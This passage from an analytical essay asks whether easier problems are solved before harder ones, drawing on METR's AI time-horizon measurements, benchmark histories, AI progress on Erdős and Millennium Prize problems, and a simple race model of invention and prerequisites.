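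He also found that the forecasts were not very diverse. About 70% of those in one collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Members of such groups read and influence one another, so a hundred forecasts may contain only a few independent opinions. The left-turn prediction is also limited as evidence, because people remember it for having been wrong. Nobody collected all the predictions that economists made in 2004 and checked how many were right.

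A survey with a fixed list avoids that kind of selection, but its tasks are not independent either. Language models made essay writing feasible by 2023, improved translation and, with further training, reached the top of the Putnam. An expert in 2016 who did not foresee language models would have placed all three tasks too late relative to laundry and LEGO. The 48 pairs therefore provide far fewer than 48 independent tests, and the low score could reflect one large surprise as much as a general inability to rank tasks.

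## Human working time as a measure of difficulty for AI

Researchers can measure a task's difficulty by timing people doing it, instead of asking experts how hard it looks. This measure does not depend on whether an AI system ever succeeds at the task. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, based its best-known measure of AI progress on such times.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking out the shell script from four file names takes a person three seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes about an hour, and the longest tasks take up to 30 hours. Professionals with about five years of experience on average attempted most of the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful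 attempts, an average that one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary mean. Kwa and colleagues then ran each AI model about eight times on every task and fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds and t is the time the task takes people. The fit gives h and β for each model. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The slope β measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. It averages about 0.6 on these tasks, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

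Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of one hour. A four-hour task is two doublings longer, so the model's chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^1.2), or 23%. Its chance on a 15-minute task is 77%, and it reaches 80% on tasks of about 12 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

Longer tasks may be harder simply because they have more steps at which something can go wrong. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, explores a model in which an agent runs a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a person. If the risk is 1% a minute, the agent completes 74% of half-hour tasks, 55% of one-hour tasks and 30% of two-hour tasks.

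### How well human time predicts success

The logarithm of the time a task takes humans accounted for about 80% of the variation in success rates averaged across all the models. If both quantities followed bell-shaped distributions, models would do better at the shorter task in about 85% of pairs. That is slightly better than the hit rates for metals and gases, though success rates here stand in for the dates when tasks were first solved. The models came out over six years, so a task with a high average success rate is usually one that models learned to do early.

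Much of this agreement comes from comparing very short tasks with very long ones. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. They found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of time. Progress from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

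Part of the reason may be that some of the measured time has little to do with how hard the work itself is. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

The ranking also depends on whose time is measured. Kwa and colleagues took a handful of real problems from METR's own software and timed both contractors and the staff who maintained the code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One task, which required only simple comments in ten files, took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93. Three AI models made about 30 attempts at it and essentially never succeeded. The maintainer's time would rank it among the easiest tasks, but the contractor's time better reflects how hard it was for AI, because a model,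 like a contractor, starts without knowing the project.

### Messy tasks

Two tasks that take people the same amount of time can differ in ways that affect how well AI systems do them. Kwa and colleagues therefore listed 16 features that make real work messier than a test, such as a changing environment, a limited resource or irreversible mistakes. They scored each of the longer tasks by the number of these features it had. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

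Each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points compared with what the task's length predicted. Four extra points would therefore lower it by about 32 percentage points, more than the difference between a 15-minute task and a one-hour task for the model in the example above. However, messiness accounted for only a quarter of the variation that task length did not explain. The relationship also cannot stay linear up to the messiness score of a research paper, because the predicted success rate would fall below zero.

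Messiness is also a less independent measure than time, because Kwa and colleagues chose features they expected to trouble current models. They acknowledge that this selection may exaggerate the effect of messiness and make the scores less useful for much later systems. But models improved on messy tasks about as fast as on tidy ones. On tasks under an hour, success rates in both groups rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025. This suggests that AI will solve a messy task later than a tidy one of the same length, but that messy tasks are not beyond its reach.

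### Horizons from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos

Time horizons have grown from minutes to many hours in about three years. The table combines estimates from several versions of METR's tasks and calculations, so small differences between models mean little.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | October 2024 | 29 minutes |
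| o1 | December 2024 | 39 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The last entries are very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite has few very long tasks and that most of their lengths were guessed rather than measured. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

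Errors in the human times affect the horizons more than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that counting people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%, and that a consistent error as large as the difference between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Bias could still matter if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, but the available data were not enough to tell whether it did.

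METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an AI system works alone. AI agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that AI can do any two-hour job, because METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a program that scores the result, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score.

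Even among METR's own tasks, much of the variation in whether a model succeeds is not explained by task length. METR looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, which was close to GPT-5's time horizon at the time. An agent using GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of them and always failed at another third. A 50% success rate at a given length therefore mostly reflects a mixture of tasks the model can do and tasks it can't.

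*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes a suite with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that called for judgement than on coding. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

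### The same hour in different domains

Most of METR's tasks involve software, so they cannot show whether an hour of programming is as hard for AI as an hour of other work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons for nine existing benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and added driving data from Tesla. The human times were rougher than in the original study, and some were only estimates.

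| Domain | 50% time horizon in 2025 | Rate of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, science questions and contest mathematics | 50 to 200 minutes or more | doubled every 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | measured differently | doubled about every 20 months |
| Questions about videos | not meaningful | not meaningful |

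These differences are large enough that, in many pairs of tasks from different domains, the longer task is easier for AI. Suppose a model has a horizon of 100 minutes in programming and two minutes in operating a computer, with the usual slope of 0.6 in both. Its chance of success is 61% on a one-hour programming task but only 20% on a ten-minute task operating a computer. Within each domain, shorter tasks are still easier. Wang and colleagues' puzzles, described earlier, showed the same difference between comparisons within one kind of task and comparisons across kinds.

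Poor tools may explain some of the gap. The paper introducing OSWorld, one of the computer-use benchmarks, traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. But METR points out that horizons were also short on WebArena, where agents can read a web page's underlying code.

For video, length barely predicted difficulty. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67% about videos of half an hour to an hour. METR suspects that a longer video does not add steps, because the question is about as complicated either way. This fits Ord's explanation, in which longer tasks are harder because they give more chances to fail. Video length also differs from the time a person needs to answer, since people can skip through the video.

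METR also tested price as a measure of difficulty, using a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs. It found no significant relationship between what a job paid and whether OpenAI's o1 succeeded at it. Nguyen and Fithian cite an April 2026 study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues, which found that human time also predicted AI success poorly across thousands of labour-market tasks.

Both effects appear in real work at OpenAI. The company's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimates how often agents completed its researchers' tasks without help. In October they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The odds of success fell by a factor of 1.6 with one doubling of task length, close to the factor of 1.8 in METR's suite.

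The kind of work made a bigger difference. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for broader categories from the same report, including 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure. Length may explain some of these differences if monitoring tasks tend to be short, but it is unlikely to explain them all. If the odds of success fall by a factor of 1.6 with each doubling of length, the average launching task would have to be about 16 times as long as the average monitoring task.

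OpenAI's results also imply a 50% horizon of less than about three hours on its own research, far below the 16 hours or more that METR had measured for another company's model months earlier. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that horizons are much shorter on real work than on benchmarks and are growing more slowly. A forecaster who compares a benchmark task with a real one needs to allow for this gap. The messiness results suggest that the gap varies from task to task, so it could also change the order of difficulty among real tasks.

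### Difficulty estimated from the results themselves

Researchers can also estimate difficulty without timing anyone. Item response theory, a set of methods from the design of school and psychological tests, works out the difficulty of questions and the ability of the people answering them from the same answers. Questions that only the strongest candidates get right receive a high difficulty, and candidates who get difficult questions right receive a high ability. In the simplest version, known as the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between the two:

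p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

The chance of success is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher, and 27% when it is one unit lower. METR's curve has the same shape, but METR sets each task's difficulty in advance as the logarithm of human time and estimates only the abilities.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to whole benchmarks. It models the expected score as 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is a slope. This puts models on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, provided that other models' scores connect the benchmarks.

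Suppose model A scores 60% on one benchmark and model B scores 60% on another. A third model takes both and scores 80% on A's benchmark and 40% on B's. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on A's benchmark and 2 to 3 on B's, so they are six times as high on A's. If the slopes are equal, B's odds should also be six times as high on A's benchmark as on its own. B's odds on its own benchmark are 3 to 2, so on A's they should be 9 to 1, which is a score of about 90%. A scored 60% there, so B is the more capable model.

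Epoch AI tracks progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses this method. The index can combine many benchmarks because it doesn't require data on how long tasks take humans, but Nguyen and Fithian note that its units are harder to interpret than hours.

This scale is of little use for testing whether easier problems are solved first, because it derives difficulty from the AI results themselves, which makes the test circular. It also cannot rank the tasks that every model fails, which are the ones a forecaster most needs to rank. If every model scores zero on two tasks, the results show only that both are harder than anything the models can do, not which is harder. Human time can rank them, though possibly in the wrong order.

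Using a single scale assumes that all AI systems find roughly the same things hard, which can be tested. Kwa and colleagues found some support for this in their suite, where the average correlation between two models' results across tasks was 0.73. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the models' abilities with their own item response model, which takes task difficulty largely from the AI results. Once rescaled, these abilities matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² of 0.996). They think METR's chart may therefore track general ability at software tasks more closely than it tracks human time. A single scale would work less well for systems with different strengths. If one model is better at mathematics and another at using a screen, one number per model cannot predict their scores in both areas.

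### The order in which AI systems mastered four benchmarks

Four recent benchmarks differ greatly in how hard people find them. FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems that can take a specialist days. Humanity's Last Exam contains specialist questions from about a hundred academic subjects, and no individual could answer more than a fraction of them. ARC-AGI-2 consists of puzzles with coloured grids. At least two ordinary people solved each puzzle within two attempts, typically in minutes. OSWorld 2.0 consists of everyday computer tasks that take people minutes to several hours.

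So far, AI systems have followed the order that human difficulty predicts, reaching high scores on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles before the FrontierMath Tier 4 mathematics problems. The best models scored under 5% on ARC-AGI-2 when it appeared in March 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached about 85% in February 2026. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from about 5% in July 2025 to about a third in February 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored nearly 98% in September 2026.

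Computer work is an exception to the pattern. People find a half-hour desktop job far easier than a research problem in mathematics, yet many desktop jobs of that length in *OSWorld 2.0* were still hard for agents in the year that AI systems nearly completed FrontierMath Tier 4. Agents had earlier shown the same weakness on the shorter tasks in the original OSWorld, which took people a median of about 112 seconds. According to Epoch AI, people succeeded at about 73% of these tasks when the best systems managed a little over 40%. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 scored 75% on a repaired version, so agents had caught up with people on these tasks before longer ones replaced them.

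Humanity's Last Exam is the hardest of the four to place. Models scored under 10% when it appeared in January 2025 and roughly 40 to 55% in early 2026, depending partly on whether they could search the web. Working time is also a poor measure of its questions' difficulty, since a specialist may immediately know an answer that a non-specialist couldn't find in a week.

Changes and flaws in the tests make all these comparisons less exact. In June 2026 Epoch AI replaced the original 50 problems of FrontierMath Tier 4 with a corrected set of 43, after finding errors in 42% of the problems across the whole FrontierMath collection. Early and late scores therefore come from different versions of the test. Reviewers disputed many of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam, so even a perfect system might not score 100%. Kwa and colleagues point out that the exam's creators also discarded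 questions that the best models of the time could answer. The first scores were low partly because of that selection, so they exaggerate how far AI then was from answering expert questions in general.

### Easy questions that models get wrong

A benchmark score can also hide failures on the benchmark's easiest questions. *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) tested several families of language models on tasks such as addition, unscrambling words and questions about geography and science. Models did better on the questions that people considered easier, but users could not count on a correct answer even to the easiest ones. This was also true of the larger and more heavily trained models, which improved mostly on harder questions. Universitat Politècnica de València's *Large artificial intelligence language models,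 increasingly unreliable* describes this as a mismatch between where people expect models to fail and where they do.

The finding is more about reliability than order. A system can solve most easy questions before most hard ones and still get some easy ones wrong, just as 15 of every 100 pairs are reversed when the hit rate is 0.85.

Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures by newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They selected these examples, which therefore show that the problem persisted but not how common it was. By then, failures on the shortest software tasks had nearly disappeared. In tests by Kwa and colleagues, GPT-4 completed 98% of tasks that take people under 30 seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 completed all of them.

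On longer tasks, AI systems' failures are mostly consistent across attempts. Nguyen and Fithian examined sets of repeated attempts by the same system at the same task. If the time a task takes humans were the only thing that determined the chance of success, and each attempt were independent, about 60% of the sets would be all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%. Running a system several times on a sample of the relevant tasks therefore reveals weaknesses that task length would not predict.

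## Open mathematical problems

Open mathematical problems have no human solution times, so their difficulty has to be measured some other way. The easiest measure to look up is how long a problem has been open, but this reflects neglect as well as difficulty, because a problem can stay open for a century with few people working on it.

### How long conjectures stay open

A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians have proposed but neither proved nor disproved. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes a set of conjectures that AI Impacts collected from Wikipedia in 2014 and rechecked in 2020. AI Impacts used the Kaplan-Meier method, which counts a conjecture that is still open up to its present age and then drops it from the calculation. If ten conjectures reach the age of 50 and mathematicians then solve one, the estimated share still open falls by a tenth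 at that age. The resulting curve is close to an exponential with a half-life of 117 years, so about half the conjectures are still open after 117 years and a quarter after 234.

Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, also used Wikipedia's list. They found dates for 144 conjectures, 60 solved and 84 open. Their simplest model gives each conjecture a 1% chance of being solved per year, which implies an average wait of 100 years and a half-life of 69 years. They put little trust in this model because three other distributions fitted about as well, and because Wikipedia seems to leave out many conjectures that took between a few years and a few decades to solve. Bergal adds that especially hard conjectures may be more likely to become famous, which would make the typical wait look too long.

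If conjectures are solved at a constant rate λ per year, the share still open after t years is e^(−λt). If λ is 0.01, a conjecture posed yesterday and one that has been open for 200 years both have about a 10% chance of being solved in the next decade. A problem's age would then not help a forecaster predict how soon it will be solved.

It is easy to overlook that if a problem has the same chance of being solved every year, the years it has already gone unsolved don't change its future chances. Hisano and Sornette estimated a 41% chance that somebody would settle P versus NP by 2024. (The problem asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check.) They say they allowed for growth in the number of mathematicians, but a constant 1% chance a year also gives 41% over the 53 years from 1971, when the problem was posed. By 2012 it had already gone unsolved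 for 41 of those years, so at that constant rate the chance of a solution in the remaining 12 was only 11%.

A constant solution rate would be surprising if conjectures differ in difficulty and receive steady effort. Suppose half of them have a 4% chance of being solved each year and the other half 0.5%. The average starts at 2.25%, but after 50 years most of the easier ones have been solved and the average for those still open is about 1%. After 100 years it is 0.6%. If the real rate did not fall like this, either conjectures differ less in difficulty than mathematicians think, or growing effort and better methods offset the increasing difficulty of those that remained. Hisano and Sornette conclude that growth in the number of mathematicians hides the true distribution, so the data cannot show whether people solve easier conjectures first.

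*Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists conjectures proved since 1960. Mathematicians proved the first four between 1962 and 1973, which was 60, 78, 8 and 24 years after they were posed. These waits are not a reliable measure of difficulty, because they also depend on when each conjecture was posed. The Heawood conjecture, about colouring maps on surfaces with holes, went unproved for nearly ten times as long as the Adams conjecture, mostly because it was posed much earlier. Their proofs came only three years apart, with Heawood's first.

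### From forgotten Erdős problems to famous ones

The longest record of AI systems working on open problems covers those posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who left thousands and offered cash for solutions to some. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began listing them on a website. By August 2026 the site listed 1,217 problems, 652 of them open, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

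Some problems on the list had already been solved, but nobody had noticed. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), an OpenAI executive claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten problems, but the model had found solutions already in print. That Christmas, two amateurs, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, announced an AI solution to problem 333. Within hours, another user of the site pointed out that Erdős himself had solved it in 1977.

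Barreto and Price succeeded in January 2026, when they used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728 and nobody could find an earlier proof. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that the model made little headway when they described a problem as open, so they presented the problem as easier than it was. The same month, a team led by Google DeepMind reported running its Gemini model on 700 problems. The model solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more.

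Mathematicians judged most of these early successes to be easy. In April 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao described AI models as very good at searching long lists for easy problems, work he called too tedious for people to want to do. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), he also warned of "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". Bloom similarly considered many of the Erdős problems that AI solved obscure, and their solutions straightforward variations on well-known techniques.

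On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had settled a famous open problem. The model found a counterexample to Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Cambridge mathematician Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal without hesitation, and that no earlier AI proof had come close to that standard.

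AI systems therefore solved obscure problems before a famous one, as we would expect if easier problems are solved first. But hundreds of less famous Erdős problems were still open, and AI systems had tried some of them. That same month, another DeepMind team reported that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 formal statements of Erdős problems, at a few hundred dollars each. So either many obscure problems are harder than they look, or solving them takes more computing than DeepMind used.

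Most mathematicians had also believed the unit-distance conjecture, which was false. Attempts to prove a false statement always fail, so decades of failed proofs are poor evidence that the counterexample was hard to find. These attempts resemble Wu's flawed approaches, which fail whether a problem is easy or hard.

Which problems are solved first also depends on which ones people choose to try. In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten more results by GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, said that a publicly available Claude model had reproduced about half of them within 24 hours, using a generic prompt and no internet access, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*. Those problems may have been open until August mainly because nobody had asked a model to solve them. The test favoured Claude, however, because Alpöge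 already knew that AI could solve every problem he gave it.

### Sixty-eight problems chosen in advance

A fairer test fixes the problems and the effort beforehand. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* describes a benchmark of 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Bloom chose the problems he considered most difficult and interesting, and included only those whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

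Models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, because there was no answer key like the one Epoch AI uses to grade FrontierMath Tier 4. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It had no internet access but could consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers.

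GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, and the other four models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, resolved none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture in the official run, but doing so cost $405, so the result did not count. Epoch AI then made further attempts with larger budgets and different settings. Across all attempts, which cost over $220,000, Astra resolved five.

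| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 (colouring infinite graphs) | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 (prime factors of sums) | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 (sets whose subsets all have different sums) | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 (trees inside graphs) | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 (graphs that avoid a given pattern) | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

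Astra's failures were also consistent. Epoch AI completed two to five attempts on each of 56 other conjectures, and all 172 failed. Repeated attempts therefore separate the problems Astra can solve from the rest quite well. However, they cannot show whether the five problems were the easiest by any independent measure, because Bloom did not rank the 68 against one another. Erdős's cash prizes might provide such a ranking, although he set them by importance as well as difficulty.

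Age would have been a poor guide. Problem 1 dates from 1931 and was probably the oldest open Erdős problem. Mathematicians had proved many special cases of problem 548, which had been open since 1962, yet Bloom found Astra's full proof surprisingly short. He considers the proof of problem 571 the most difficult of the five.

The scores probably understate Astra's mathematical ability, because translating an argument into Lean can be harder than finding it. OpenAI's unit-distance proof was 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because the proof needed a deep result that Lean's library lacked and that had to be derived. Conjectures whose proofs rely on results missing from the library are therefore harder in this test than on paper.

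In October OpenAI released more than 700 proofs, and by 29 October people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems in the set, according to the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). At Hisano and Sornette's rate of 1% a year, solving that many would have taken about 29 years. A historical rate can therefore be a poor guide once a new method arrives. To find out whether easier Erdős problems were solved faster, someone would need to know how many of the nearly 600 open problems that Bloom left out were also solved, and how much effort was spent on each problem.

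### Navier-Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven problems. One concerns the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The problem is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with its speed growing to infinity in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that it can.

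The proof is probably correct, but mathematicians have not finished examining it. In the proof, an outside force pushes a fluid that starts at rest, a setup that Clay's statement of the problem allows. Clay said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" but promised an unhurried review. In October a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof does not match the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean version solves the problem.

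Mathematicians want to know whether the flow can also break down without an outside force. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed on 20 November that it can. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, they posted the paper without the numerical data needed to check a key step and said that the data would follow.

OpenAI's effort was also a rough test of whether famous problems are solved in the order people expect. On 1 September the company set its system to work on all six Millennium Prize problems that were still open. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). It solved Navier-Stokes, which everybody had expected to be next, the mathematician Martin Hairer told NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems.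 Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026).

Hairer said this afterwards, so hindsight may have influenced him, and the two problems received unequal effort. About 100 agents first solved an easier problem about the related Euler equations. OpenAI then assigned about 10,000 agents to Navier-Stokes for 88 hours. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that Navier-Stokes took about 130 billion of the 300 billion tokens the system generated across all the problems.

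Another of the six, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November. It dates from 1859 and implies that the number of primes up to any given point stays as close as possible to a known estimate. On 20 November Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). No one has read the whole proof, but dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several separate programs had checked the logic.

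A problem can stay open because too few people work on it, even when it carries a million-dollar prize. In October OpenAI announced a proof of the first half of the Yang-Mills problem, which asks whether the theory behind three of the four fundamental forces is mathematically sound. A committee of five physicists convened by OpenAI accepted the proof on 10 November. It builds on Tadeusz Balaban's work from the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. He guesses that the second half, which has no such groundwork, is "pretty far off".

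If problems are ranked by how much work people have put into them without success, the Riemann hypothesis and Navier-Stokes rank far above a forgotten Erdős question. By that measure, AI systems have solved the harder problem first in a great many pairs. But OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing for Navier-Stokes, thousands of times the $300 that Epoch AI allowed for each Erdős conjecture. An obscure problem that remains unsolved after a $300 attempt might be solved with $3,000, or it might be harder than Navier-Stokes. Nobody has spent enough on the obscure problems to find out.

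## Why easier problems often come first, and why some do not

Navier-Stokes and an obscure Erdős problem differ in difficulty, but also in how much people have spent on them. A simple race model combines the two. It assumes that researchers solve each problem at a constant rate, roughly the chance of a solution per year:

rate = effort / difficulty

If people work on problems A and B at the same time, the chance that they solve A first is

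rate of A / (rate of A + rate of B)

Suppose B is three times as hard as A. With equal effort, A is solved at a rate of 1 and B at a rate of 1/3, so B is solved second 75% of the time. If B receives five times as much effort as A, its rate rises to 5/3 and it comes second only 37.5% of the time. If B receives three times as much effort, the rates are equal and difficulty doesn't predict the order. Researchers can also strengthen the effect of difficulty by preferring problems that look easy. If they give B a third as much effort as A, B comes second 90% of the time.

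In the threshold model described earlier, each problem takes a fixed amount of work, so with equal effort, the easier one is always solved first. In the race model, which adds luck, a problem three times harder than another is still solved first in a quarter of cases at equal effort, purely by chance. Historians who look for a reason behind every reversal will therefore sometimes find one that isn't real.

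Luck matters less, and differences in difficulty and effort matter more, when a solution needs many steps than when it needs a single insight. Suppose A and B each take four successive steps, and each step of B is three times as hard as each step of A. The race then works like a best-of-seven series in which A has a 75% chance of winning each game, and A comes first 93% of the time. If B receives five times as much effort as A, A comes first only 24% of the time.

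Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, describes a similar model in words. His blog essay *Epistemic standards for “Why did it take so long to invent X?”* (The Roots of Progress) treats innovation as a random process that speeds up when there is more economic pressure to solve a problem and when more educated people have the time, materials and money to try. Crawford (2022) later added that an invention will not happen if it is technically impossible or has no market, which corresponds to a rate of zero in the race model.

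### Prerequisites

If A is a prerequisite for B, A comes first no matter how much effort people put into B. In cascade cooling, for example, each liquefied gas supplied the cold needed to liquefy the next.

A prerequisite can also delay an easy problem until after a harder one is solved. Suppose again that B is three times as hard as A, but nobody can start on A without first solving a prerequisite that is as hard as B. If each problem receives equal effort once work on it can start, researchers solve the prerequisite before B half the time, and then have a 75% chance of solving A before B. A therefore comes first only 37.5% of the time, the same as if there were no prerequisite and B received five times as much effort as A.

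*The Contours of Cultural Evolution* describes innovation as the recombination of existing elements into new structures, which then become elements for further combinations. On this view, nearly every invention requires earlier ones.

The classic evidence is that different people often make the same invention at about the same time. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) listed 148 such cases and argued that once its preconditions are in place, an invention is inevitable and doesn't depend on any single inventor. According to an essay quoted in (Roughly) Daily, the sociologist Robert Merton had found 261 cases by 1961. The essay's examples include Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan, who both patented light bulbs in 1880, and Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle, who independently invented the jet engine in the 1930s. Another case is Cailletet and Pictet, who made their announcements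 about oxygen in the same month.

In the race model, frequent near-ties suggest that the rate of success often rises sharply not long before an invention, as it would when the last prerequisite arrives. Suppose an invention has been possible for centuries, and each of two teams would need 500 years on average to make it. After one succeeds, the other has only about a 0.2% chance of succeeding independently within the next year. If each needs five years on average, the chance is 18%.

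Simultaneous invention would also become more common if many people suddenly took an interest in a problem. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* argues that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools accumulate and enough investigators turn to the problem. We cannot tell from simultaneous invention alone which condition mattered more.

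People who invent or discover the same thing at about the same time may still have shared an influence. *Progression of the Inevitable* points out that Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace both arrived at natural selection after reading the same book on population by Thomas Malthus. We also can't tell how common such cases are from a list of them, because the list leaves out the inventions that only one person made. The Roots of Progress adds that some of the stories are exaggerated, partly because people disagree about what counts as the invention.

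Prerequisites are easy to misidentify because a working demonstration can lack whatever makes an invention practical. Hero's engine, a small steam turbine from antiquity, does not show that the Romans could have built practical steam engines. It had very little torque, and by one analysis James Watt's engine produced about a quarter of a million times as much.

The Roots of Progress presents the electronic computer as the best kind of evidence that one invention needed an earlier one. Engineers had strong military reasons to want fast calculation and had already completed machines with mechanical relays. ENIAC, finished in 1945, used vacuum tubes instead and multiplied over 2,000 times as fast as the Harvard Mark I, a relay machine. Crawford concludes that a practical computer could not have come before the vacuum tube amplifier of 1907. Showing that an invention could have come earlier is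 much harder, because every part must have been available. The first ancestor of the bicycle seemed to need only wood and iron, until a reader told Crawford that it reportedly had brass ball bearings, a much newer technology.

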